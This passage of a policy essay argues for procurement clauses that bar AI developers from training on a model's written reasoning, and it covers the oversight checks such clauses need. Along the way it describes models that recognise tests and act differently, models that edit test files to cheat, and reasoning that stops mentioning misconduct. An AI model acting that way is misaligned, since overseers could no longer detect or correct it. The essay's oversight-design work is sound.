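A condition on pretraining data could still pass the test, because the pretrained network is part of the product. But a production requirement in a technical specification must also be proportionate to the contract's value and aims, so a town that spends €50,000 a year on a chat assistant could hardly demand a new pretraining run.

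These rules may change. The Commission's *Proposal for a regulation on public contracts and concessions* (2026), published on September 9, would merge three directives into one directly applicable law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes overhaul of public procurement rules with €650m savings predicted* (2026). The proposal was with the European Parliament and the Council by late October, according to FSFE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026). Article 67 continues to apply until a new law replaces it.

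Two parts of the proposal could affect training conditions. Buyers would have more freedom to negotiate with bidders, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. They could then find out what a practice costs before requiring it. The proposal also favors European suppliers. If that led governments to buy fewer American models, those governments would have less influence over how American developers train their models.

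### British rules and agreements

Britain kept a version of the link rule after it left the EU. Its 2016 concession regulations, set out in *Rules on the award of concession contracts*, let buyers specify a production process that was proportionate and linked to the contract. The Procurement Act 2023, which now governs most new purchases outside Scotland, also requires criteria for choosing a supplier to relate to the subject matter. It bars buyers from specifying a design where they could appropriately specify performance. A buyer worried about scheming could argue that performance tests are not an adequate substitute when a model may recognise them.

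The British government's procurement policy note on AI, PPN 017 of February 2025, mainly concerns bidders that use AI to write their tenders or deliver a service, and suggests questions for buyers to ask about that use. It also advises buyers to stop bidders from training AI systems on confidential tender documents. This restriction limits the data a company may use but not how it trains.

Britain's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, from 2020, advise officials to describe the problem they want solved and leave the choice of solution open. That advice suits ordinary software, but an official who followed it would have little reason to ask how a developer rewarded its model during training. The guidelines discuss training data mostly as a source of bias.

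The government has also signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, in February 2025, and OpenAI, in July 2025. These are voluntary statements of intent about using AI in public services and sharing information on its risks. They don't commit either company to a training method. They also aren't purchase contracts, so the government has no payment to withhold if a company stops cooperating.

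A research partnership announced in December 2025 relates more closely to training. Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, agreed to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning. The work could help a future buyer decide whether to bar developers from applying training rewards to that reasoning, but the partnership places no such restriction on Google.

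## When have government buyers changed what a whole industry makes?

Government purchasing has sometimes changed products that everyone buys. The usual example is Energy Star, a US label for energy-efficient products. Federal agencies bought only a few percent of the country's office equipment in the 1990s, yet two years after President Clinton told them to buy labelled computers, 93 percent of new monitors qualified for the label. But qualifying cost manufacturers very little. Airbags cost much more, and when the government bought cars with them in the 1980s, few private buyers did the same.

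### Energy Star computers

In the early 1990s, a typical office computer sat idle about 80 percent of the time it was switched on, according to *Energy Star Computers* (Johnson and Zoi, 1992). Laptops could already enter a low-power "sleep" state to save their batteries, but desktop computers could not. Manufacturers blamed a lack of demand. Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012) quotes a product developer whose marketing department had said not to bother.

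The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the Energy Star label in June 1992. To qualify, a computer or monitor had to be able to drop to 30 watts or less when idle, about 70 percent below normal use. The EPA consulted manufacturers and deliberately chose a standard most of them could meet quickly. A stricter standard would have saved more energy per machine, but fewer companies would have adopted it.

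On April 21, 1993, Clinton ordered agencies to buy only computers, monitors and printers that met the Energy Star standard, and gave them 180 days to comply. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), calls the government "the largest purchaser of computer equipment in the world". *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* (Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues) reports that manufacturers had paid little attention to the label until then, but that participation "skyrocketed" almost overnight. According to Energy Star, all the major manufacturers were taking part by the end of 1994, and buyers could choose from more than 2,000 qualifying models.

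The table gives the percentage of new equipment that qualified, from the Buildings Energy Data Book's *Total Office Equipment Shipments (Millions) and ENERGY STAR Market Share* (2012).

| Product | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 41 | 50 | 73 | 92 |
| Monitors | 19 | 50 | 93 | 95 |
| Printers | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Fax machines | No figure | No figure | 14 | 91 |

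Federal purchases alone can't explain these figures. Harris and Johnson, in *Potential Energy, Cost, and CO2 Savings from Energy-Efficient Government Purchasing*, put the federal share of national office equipment sales at only 3 to 5 percent. The low cost of complying probably explains more. Manufacturers told the EPA that they could make large efficiency gains at little or no cost, partly because they had already developed the technology for laptops. Once a company had designed a monitor with a sleep mode for federal customers, it also had little reason to keep making monitors without one for other buyers.

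Manufacturers also expected other customers to copy the federal government, and some did. In *Energy-Efficient Purchasing by State and Local Government*, Harris, Brown and colleagues describe a growing number of states and cities that adopted purchasing policies using the same criteria, so they did not have to write their own technical standards. Consumers may have helped too, since participants in the EPA's focus groups had said they would pay more for products that were better for the environment.

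The label might have spread without the order. In 1992 Johnson and Zoi already thought it "only a matter of time" before most computers had a sleep mode. The share of fax machines with the label rose from 14 to 91 percent in three years, although Clinton's order did not name them. The order applied to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Judging by the timing, I think the order sped up a change that was already likely.

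The announcement may also have mattered more than the purchases. In their forecasts, Harris and Johnson assumed that only about 20 percent of federal purchases of energy-using products met the government's efficiency criteria in 2000. That assumption covers everything from refrigerators to boilers, but it suggests that many purchasing officers were not following the policy.

The first standard required machines to have a sleep mode but didn't require manufacturers to turn it on. Later versions required them to turn it on before sale. A rule on AI training could have a similar gap if it required developers to search for training tasks that reward cheating but not to fix them.

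President George W. Bush tried the same approach in 2001, when he told agencies to buy devices that use no more than one watt on standby, where practical. Harris and colleagues estimated that meeting this limit would cost manufacturers up to about $1 per device. The government's list of low-standby products grew from 80 models by 6 manufacturers in January 2002 to nearly 1,500 by 27 manufacturers a year later, though some of that growth may reflect companies reporting products they already made. Harris and colleagues predicted that savings across the country would be about 17 times the savings in federal buildings.

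### Fictitious products that won the label

For most products, the government relied on manufacturers' own figures when it awarded the Energy Star label. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office tested this system by inventing four companies and 20 products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of the products won certification, two were unsuccessful and three had received no answer when the test ended.

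One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A fictitious computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. Real companies then contacted two of the invented manufacturers to buy their products, so the label attracted buyers even for products that didn't exist.

Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products in GAO's test. The check worked for two of them, where the programme had chosen the verifying firm. GAO tested only how products got the label, not the spot checks that officials said they carried out on products already in shops.

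Wendt, in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, describes how the programme moved to third-party certification after this embarrassment. Under this system, an independent body reviews a product's test results before the manufacturer can use the label.

### Green buildings in California

The best causal evidence on whether public purchasing standards spread to private buyers comes from green buildings. LEED is a certificate that the US Green Building Council, a non-profit, awards to buildings that earn enough points for environmental features such as bicycle racks and efficient heating. Some Californian cities required their own new public buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED, but left private developers free to choose.

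Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, asked whether private developers also began to use the LEED green-building standard more in cities that had adopted green procurement policies. They started with 735 cities and data from 2001 to 2008. The cities with such policies were larger, richer and greener to begin with, so they matched 26 of them with 180 cities that had no such policy but were similar in size and had a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. They left out California's four largest cities because no comparable cities existed.

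Private developers registered about 2.1 more LEED buildings a year in a city with a policy than in a matched city. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30 percent increase, but they compare a yearly gain with an average of 7.4 buildings over the whole period, so the percentage is hard to interpret. The policies also added about 0.56 public LEED buildings a year. If the estimates are right, each extra public building came with almost four extra private ones.

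Neighbouring cities, which had no such policy, registered 0.15 more private LEED buildings a year than the cities they were matched with. This makes it less likely that the result came from local officials favouring green projects when they issued building permits.

The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare the same cities before and after they adopted a policy. Private registrations still rose faster in those cities, but the difference was statistically significant only in the neighbouring cities, which were a larger sample. Matching also can't rule out some other difference, such as a local building industry that was already moving toward green building.

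Simcoe and Toffel also tested possible reasons for the effect. If the policies worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, where more people would want such buildings, but they did not. If the policies worked by making suppliers cheaper, they should have had more effect in small cities with little competition, but they did not do that either.

The remaining explanation is a coordination problem. Architects and builders were reluctant to learn LEED without customers, and developers were reluctant to commission LEED buildings without people who knew how to build them. A city's policy guaranteed some customers. Cities with a policy gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than the matched cities, though this estimate is less certain than the one for buildings. Corts (2010), whom Simcoe and Toffel cite, similarly found that more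 local filling stations began to sell ethanol when governments bought cars that could run on it.

Public purchasing can also backfire in theory. If supply is limited, the government may take green products that private customers would have bought. A fixed standard may lead companies that would have exceeded it to do only enough to pass. Simcoe and Toffel found no clear example of the government crowding out private buyers of green products. But they warn against applying their results where the government buys little, the product brings its owner few direct benefits, or the market has already settled on a standard. In green building, by contrast, governments are large customers, and LEED buildings command rents about 3 to 5 percent higher.

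### Buying airbags to prove that they work

In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required carmakers to fit front seats with airbags or self-fastening belts. The companies that made airbags were running out of customers. Raymond Peck, the road safety official who had cancelled the rule, still believed that airbags saved lives. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), Peck and Ford worked out a plan for GSA to request bids for 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags. Albaum had served on the board of an insurers' institute that campaigned for airbags, and he acknowledges that he isn't neutral.

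The road safety agency, NHTSA, paid the extra cost. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) estimates it at $1,050 per car, or about $5.3 million in total. When Ford delivered the cars in February 1985, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to everyone and encourage private companies to buy them (Dole, 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*).

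The purchase produced useful evidence. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counts 167 crashes in which airbags inflated in government cars, including police cars with airbags added later. No driver in those crashes had a severe injury, and NHTSA knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate when it should have. GAO had warned that the fleet was too small to measure how many lives airbags would save, but the fleet could show whether Ford could make them reliably and whether drivers would accept them.

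However, the purchase did not produce the private demand it was meant to create. Ford had hoped for enough orders from private fleets to build 35,000 cars. It then offered the airbag to the public as an option costing more than $800, and by February 1987 it had sold only 749 cars with one. GSA bought another 1,500 cars with airbags that April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

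Airbags spread soon afterwards, mainly for other reasons. In 1984 Dole had issued a rule that required automatic protection in 10 percent of cars made after September 1986, rising to all cars after September 1989, and gave manufacturers extra credit for airbags. Chrysler announced in 1988 that it would make driver airbags standard equipment, and news stories about drivers who walked away from terrible crashes increased demand. Manufacturers sold about 2.3 million cars with driver airbags in the 1990 model year, 27 percent of all new cars. Albaum credits the government's contracts with keeping a small airbag industry alive until then. The contracts also provided evidence about airbags, but a mass market required a rule covering every carmaker.

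An agency could copy this approach by paying one developer to try a training practice on one model and share the results. Airbags were easier to evaluate, though, because investigators could examine each crash to see whether the bag had inflated.

### How well does training against scheming fit?

These cases suggest five conditions that make a public purchasing rule more likely to spread to private sales. The table is a rough judgement of how well each case met them.

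| Condition | Energy Star computers | Green buildings | Ford's airbags | Training against scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying is cheap | Yes | Partly: higher rents offset some of the cost | No | Yes for keeping records, no for filtering pretraining data |
| Buyers can measure the property | Yes, in watts | Mostly, with a list of points | Yes, in crashes | Poorly in the finished model, better in training records |
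| All customers get one product | Probably | No | No: the airbag was an option | Likely for pretraining, less so for post-training |
| A visible label | Yes | Yes | No, but most people knew what an airbag was | None yet |
| A large or trusted buyer | Trusted, with 3 to 5 percent of sales | Large | Trusted, but the order was small | Trusted by some, with a very small share of revenue |

Government buyers' small share of sales matters less when complying is cheap. Suppose a sleep mode adds $1 to the cost of every computer, and agencies buy four of every 100. The manufacturer spends $100 to keep four sales, or $25 each, which is worthwhile if its profit per computer is more than $25. If agencies bought only one in every 200, the same feature would cost $200 per government sale. Frontier developers are closer to this second case, since Anthropic gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from government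 contracts. A practice therefore has to be very cheap for government demand alone to spread it. Keeping training records might be cheap enough, as might following a narrow rule against basing rewards on a model's written reasoning.

These products differ from AI models most clearly in who benefits. A company that buys an efficient monitor saves on electricity, and a driver with an airbag may survive a crash, but much of the benefit of a model that is less likely to scheme goes to people who never bought it.

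Scheming by an AI model is also harder to measure than an appliance's energy use. GAO notes that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate energy test results, but an inspector can catch this by measuring a refrigerator in somebody's kitchen for a month. No equivalent instrument exists for scheming, and a model might behave well for months if it had no chance to gain by misbehaving.

A label could still help if it described how a developer trained a model instead of promising that the model was safe. A bank that knew little about reinforcement learning could ask for the label, much as cities copied the federal energy criteria. Independent assessors would have to check the developer's records first, or the label could be given to models that weren't trained as described, much as the energy label was given to a petrol-powered alarm clock.

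The California study suggests that government demand could also help create a profession of outside assessors who inspect how frontier models are trained. Few people outside the developers now know how to do this, so developers can't easily hire them. Outsiders also have little reason to learn while nobody pays for inspections. If several agencies promised to pay, more people would have a reason to learn, even if the agencies bought too little AI to change how developers train their models. Private customers could then hire the same assessors.

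## How could a clause about training be written and checked?

A rule about a model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought (CoT), could fit in a page or two of contract. Outside assessors could check compliance now by sampling stored training records. The clause below bars a developer from rewarding or penalising the content of this reasoning.

### A draft clause

> **Written reasoning and training signals**
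>
> (a) *Definitions.* "Covered Model" means a language model that the agency uses under this contract, including every earlier version of its weights. "Successor" means a model that updates or replaces a Covered Model during the contract. Each Successor is a Covered Model. "Developer" means the company that trains the Covered Model. "Written Reasoning" means text that the model writes to work out what to do before it answers or acts, whether or not users see it. "Training Signal" means a score, ranking or choice of examples that affects the model's weights.
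>
> (b) *Prohibition.* The Developer must not let the content of Written Reasoning affect a Training Signal.
>
> (c) *Indirect forms.* The Developer breaches paragraph (b) if it shows Written Reasoning, or a summary of it, to a grader; keeps or discards training examples because of the content of their Written Reasoning; or trains a grader on labels produced by reading Written Reasoning.
>
> (d) *Exceptions.* The Developer may limit the length of Written Reasoning. It may choose and train on examples of reasoning about a set of written rules, if it gives the agency the rules. It may read Written Reasoning to monitor a model or find faulty training tasks, and may repair those tasks. It may use any other method listed in Schedule A.
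>
> (e) *Records.* For each training run, the Developer must keep the graders' code and instructions, a log of changes to them, saved versions of the model from at least four points in the run, and the exact input that graders received in 10,000 randomly chosen episodes. It must keep these records until three years after the agency stops using the model.
>
> (f) *Statement and notice.* Before the agency uses a Covered Model, the Developer's head of training must sign a statement that names the version and confirms compliance. The Developer must give 30 days' notice of a Successor and report any breach within seven days of discovering it.
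>
> (g) *Inspection.* Once a year, and after any reported breach, an independent assessor may examine the records at the Developer's premises and interview its staff. The assessor must tell the agency whether the Developer complied, and must not disclose trade secrets.
>
> (h) *Remedy.* After a breach, the Developer must identify the affected graders and the share of episodes affected, correct the fault in future training, and assess its effect on the model. It must not train the model to make its Written Reasoning look compliant. The agency may limit or suspend use of the model until it accepts the assessment, and may terminate the contract if the Developer conceals or repeats a breach.

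An episode is one attempt at a training task. Paragraphs (c) and (d) separate permitted uses of a model's reasoning from forbidden ones. Suppose an engineer reads the reasoning and learns that a programming task lets the model edit the test files. The engineer may fix the task for all later episodes, but may not delete only the episodes whose reasoning shows cheating, because training would then favour episodes where the model cheated without revealing it in its reasoning.

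### Three hard cases

The draft handles accidents badly. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that an error had exposed reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Webull reports that in August Anthropic put the figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 2.7 percent or more and announced controls meant to bring it below 0.1 percent. OpenAI discovered a similar mistake of its own after building a system to scan its past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

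Under the draft, both companies would have breached the contract without meaning to. Worse, OpenAI would have exposed itself to a penalty by building the scanner. The repair is to require the search and protect a developer that reports what it finds:

> (b) *Prohibition.* The Developer must not knowingly let the content of Written Reasoning affect a Training Signal. It must test every grader for exposure to Written Reasoning before using it, scan each finished run, report every exposure it finds, and keep exposed episodes below 0.1 percent. The agency will not suspend or terminate because of an exposure below that limit if the Developer finds it, reports it on time and corrects it.

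The 0.1 percent limit determines when penalties apply and does not mark a safe level. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts in the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. In a hypothetical scenario from Redwood Research, 0.1 percent of those attempts mentioned a dangerous goal and lost marks for it. That would be only 15 in every million training attempts, but frontier training runs are so large that even this might teach a model to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI staff thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood still judged that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident had added.

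A developer can also change a model's reasoning without letting any grader see it. In the experiments in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated, and its reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too. No contract could sensibly forbid developers to penalise bad outputs. It can require them to measure the side effect:

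> (i) *Effects on reasoning.* The Developer must measure how well a reader can detect misconduct from Written Reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, using tests the agency accepts. It must give the agency the results and investigate any substantial fall in detection.

OpenAI has built 13 evaluations of this kind, covering 24 test environments. A steady score would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model's reasoning might stop including one rare, important thing while staying informative about everything else.

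The remaining hard case is inheritance. Developers sometimes train a new model on text from an older one. If graders had shaped the older model's reasoning, the new model may copy the result even though no grader ever saw its own. A complete ban would be expensive, since a developer may have years of such text and no record of how every old grader worked. Disclosure and a narrower ban are more practical:

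> (j) *Inherited reasoning.* The Developer must list every earlier model whose Written Reasoning it used to train a Covered Model, and state any known exposure of that reasoning to graders. The Developer must not train on Written Reasoning from a model it knows exceeded the limit in paragraph (b), unless Schedule A permits it.

Redwood Research suspects that inheritance and the side effects of grading outputs may matter more than small accidents, and warns outside campaigners against focusing too much on the accidents. This is a good objection to the first draft, and the additions only partly address it.

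### Resellers and new versions

A reseller can't honestly sign the statement in paragraph (f), because it doesn't know how the developer trained the model. The developer has to owe the duty to the agency directly:

> (k) *Resellers.* If the Contractor is not the Developer, it must supply an undertaking signed by the Developer in which the Developer accepts this clause as a duty owed to the agency. The Contractor is not liable for a breach by the Developer that the Contractor did not know about.

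This duty depends on who trained the model, unlike the flowdown in GSA's clause. GSA should collect one commitment from each developer and let every reseller rely on it. If a developer refuses, the agency must buy another model or drop the clause.

New versions create a different problem, because a review of one model provides little information about the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. Under this clause, the developer would scan each new version and sign a new statement for it, while the full inspection would remain annual. Urgent security fixes should be exempt from the 30-day notice, with the statement due soon afterwards.

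### Five grades of evidence

**A signed statement** takes little effort and reveals almost nothing, but signing one doesn't uncover mistakes. In early 2026 an honest executive could easily have signed a false one. Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's errors praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping reasoning out of training, before OpenAI found its own mistake. Detailed questions make a statement more useful. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

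**Published documentation** lets outsiders compare a developer's claims over time, but the developer decides what to include. In its training description for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and lists broad types of data. That description is too general to have revealed the grading error.

Preserved training records can reveal the error directly. Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's 8 percent problem, if the reader knew to look for it. Another check is to change only the reasoning in a stored attempt and see whether the score changes. A developer can automate this for a very large number of attempts. Redwood thinks it would have taken a few hours of work to notice the fault and a couple of person-weeks to build a fairly reliable check before training.

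The records also need little storage. If a grader's input runs to 100,000 words, or about 600 kilobytes, 10,000 such inputs take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A developer could still lose or alter records. A tamper-evident ledger, which links each entry cryptographically to the one before, would expose later changes. But as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, such a ledger can't show that the training ran as recorded.

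**Outside review with internal access** lets people from outside the company ask why a record looks odd. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR specifically asked how far training pressure could have affected the reasoning. Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up an internal miscommunication about whether Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed to such pressure. According to METR (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for a 2026 review and shared five passages that it removed from the public version.

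Reviewers with this access can still publicly disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. But the evidence METR lists is mostly documents and answers, not graders' inputs, so the clause would require something reviewers have not routinely had.

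Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, and the best current practice reaches the lowest. They recommend the second level, which uses more internal information and relies less on company statements, as a near-term goal for leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. A review in 2026 can therefore catch mistakes and careless claims, but might miss deliberate deception.

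**Technical proof** would reduce the need to trust the developer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that each training step ran on the data and weights the developer had committed to. These proofs are very slow to produce. One earlier method took up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a model with a trillion weights could take about a day. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the field as starting to build prototypes.

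*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical method so far. The system records a compact fingerprint of the model at every update and replays a random 1 percent of updates to check them. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest tested, it made training take at most 19 percent longer. It caught nearly all the data tampering large enough to matter. However, open models now have around a trillion parameters, 500 times as many. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge the behaviour of a protected program running on its own computers.

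Even a perfect proof of training would not show whether a developer had followed the clause. It could show that an update used a score of 7, but not what the grader's input contained. The developer would also have to prove that the listed grader produced the score from an input without the reasoning. This is possible in principle, since other systems can prove which model produced an output from a given input, but nobody appears to have combined that kind of proof with proof of training for frontier reinforcement learning.

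Researchers who study arms-control-style agreements have proposed re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that this method could verify practically every property of a training run, but the developer would have to hand over the full record of the run. Special chips could also log what happens during training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such logs might show whether a developer trained a model to follow a particular set of principles, but calls implementation an open problem.

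| Evidence | What it can detect | Cost | Secrets exposed | Works at frontier scale in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Nothing by itself, though the signer may investigate first | Hours, or days with a scan | Almost none | Yes |
| Published documentation | Contradictions and changed claims | Low | Only what the developer chooses | Yes |
| Preserved training records | Graders that received reasoning, if the records are complete | Low storage costs and some engineering | None until somebody reads them | Yes |
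| Outside review with internal access | Faults in the records and misunderstandings between teams | Probably weeks of expert time | Grader code and tasks, to a few people | Yes, but a determined deceiver might pass |
| Technical proof of training | Training that differs from the record | Up to 19 percent more time in a small test | Little data, though some methods reveal the training procedure | No |

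For most purchases, an agency should ask for a signed statement backed by preserved records. It should add outside review before it gives a model access to something like a payment system.

### Would testing the finished model be enough?

An agency could instead write a performance clause, for example that the model must deceive its users in fewer than one task in 1,000. If the model's true rate of violations is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no violation. If one trial produces a violation, the agency needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

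The calculation fails if the model behaves differently when tested. If it recognises 90 percent of the trials and behaves well in all of those, only 300 of the 3,000 runs are informative, and the bound rises to 1 percent. If it recognises every trial, the runs provide no evidence of how it behaves in use. Roborhythms' blog post *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The post reports signs that Claude believed it was being tested on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1 percent of real sessions.

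The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of one another. Results from 3,000 short office questions are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works unsupervised for a week, and rewording 30 scenarios 100 times each does not produce 3,000 independent trials. The contract must also define a violation carefully, because the scoring rule can greatly change the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated that the model could complete software tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

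The same arithmetic works better on training records, because a stored record doesn't change when someone reads it. The table gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one exposed episode.

| Share of episodes exposed | Sample of 100 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 99.98 percent | Almost certain |
| 2.7 percent | 94 percent | Almost certain |
| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 95 percent |
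| 0.01 percent | 1 percent | 26 percent |

Sampling can still miss rare errors, especially if they cluster. An earlier Anthropic error affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. An assessor should therefore take extra samples from the end of a training run and from each type of task.

### Who would do the checking?

Few contracting officers could judge a grader's code, and they shouldn't have to. One team of assessors could do it for the whole government, and an agency would only need to read the team's findings. If five assessors spent a month at each of five developers every year, the work would take 25 person-months, or about two full-time jobs.

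The obvious place for that team is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It could write a standard form for the statement, test how informative a model's reasoning is, and sample records under the contract's inspection right. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has a budget of only $10 million a year, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. After the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a developer might reasonably doubt that assessors so close to the White House would be neutral.

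Other federal testing concentrates on what models can do. In July, NIST launched a platform that grades models on data reserved for testing, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). A June executive order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, with participating developers asked to provide up to 30 days' early access. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). None of these programmes appears to involve inspecting training records, and early access to a finished model wouldn't reveal what its graders had read.

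In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's standards for evaluating frontier models. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on developers' money, so they could also inspect training. They would need to hire people who understand reinforcement learning.

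The UK AI Security Institute, which has about eight times CAISI's budget, could run the same tests and sample the same records. Britain's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI don't give the institute the right to demand either, but a British purchase contract could do so by naming it as the assessor in paragraph (g).

Private assessors could also check compliance. Developers have promised little outside review on their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI at 50 percent for its commitments to such review, which cover security controls and safeguards but not its risk assessments, and gives Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10 percent each. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into government purchasing, with stronger requirements for health and defence. They also want assessors to disclose financial ties and observe a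 waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, which would make it harder for a developer to seek out a lenient assessor.

### Trade secrets

Inspection could expose a developer's training tasks and graders, and cryptography doesn't fully prevent this. A proof can hide the data and weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that it does not hide the training process, because the public method for checking the proof essentially contains that process. Secrecy also makes safety problems harder to assess. Redwood struggled to judge how much OpenAI's accident mattered, partly because the scale of reinforcement learning is a commercial secret.

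The best reply is that an assessor can see a secret without publishing it. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and to security firms that try to break into their systems. METR compared Anthropic's unredacted report with the public version and judged the deletions reasonable. An assessor checking this clause could work on the developer's computers and take away only the number of records it read, the number with exposed reasoning and an explanation of any breach. It would not need the model's weights, which are among the most dangerous things to expose. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that an auditor denied technical information can give much weaker assurance about a model.

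The clause should also limit what confidentiality can cover. When METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI did not use its review to change any conclusions, but METR itself says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government contract can be stricter:

> (l) *Confidentiality.* The Developer may remove trade secrets from a public version of the assessor's report. It may not change the assessor's conclusions or withhold them from the agency.

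A developer may also fear that if the agency learned which refusals the model had been trained to make, it might press the developer to remove them. The assessor should therefore report only on compliance with this clause, and the agency should have no right to use the inspection to collect any other information.
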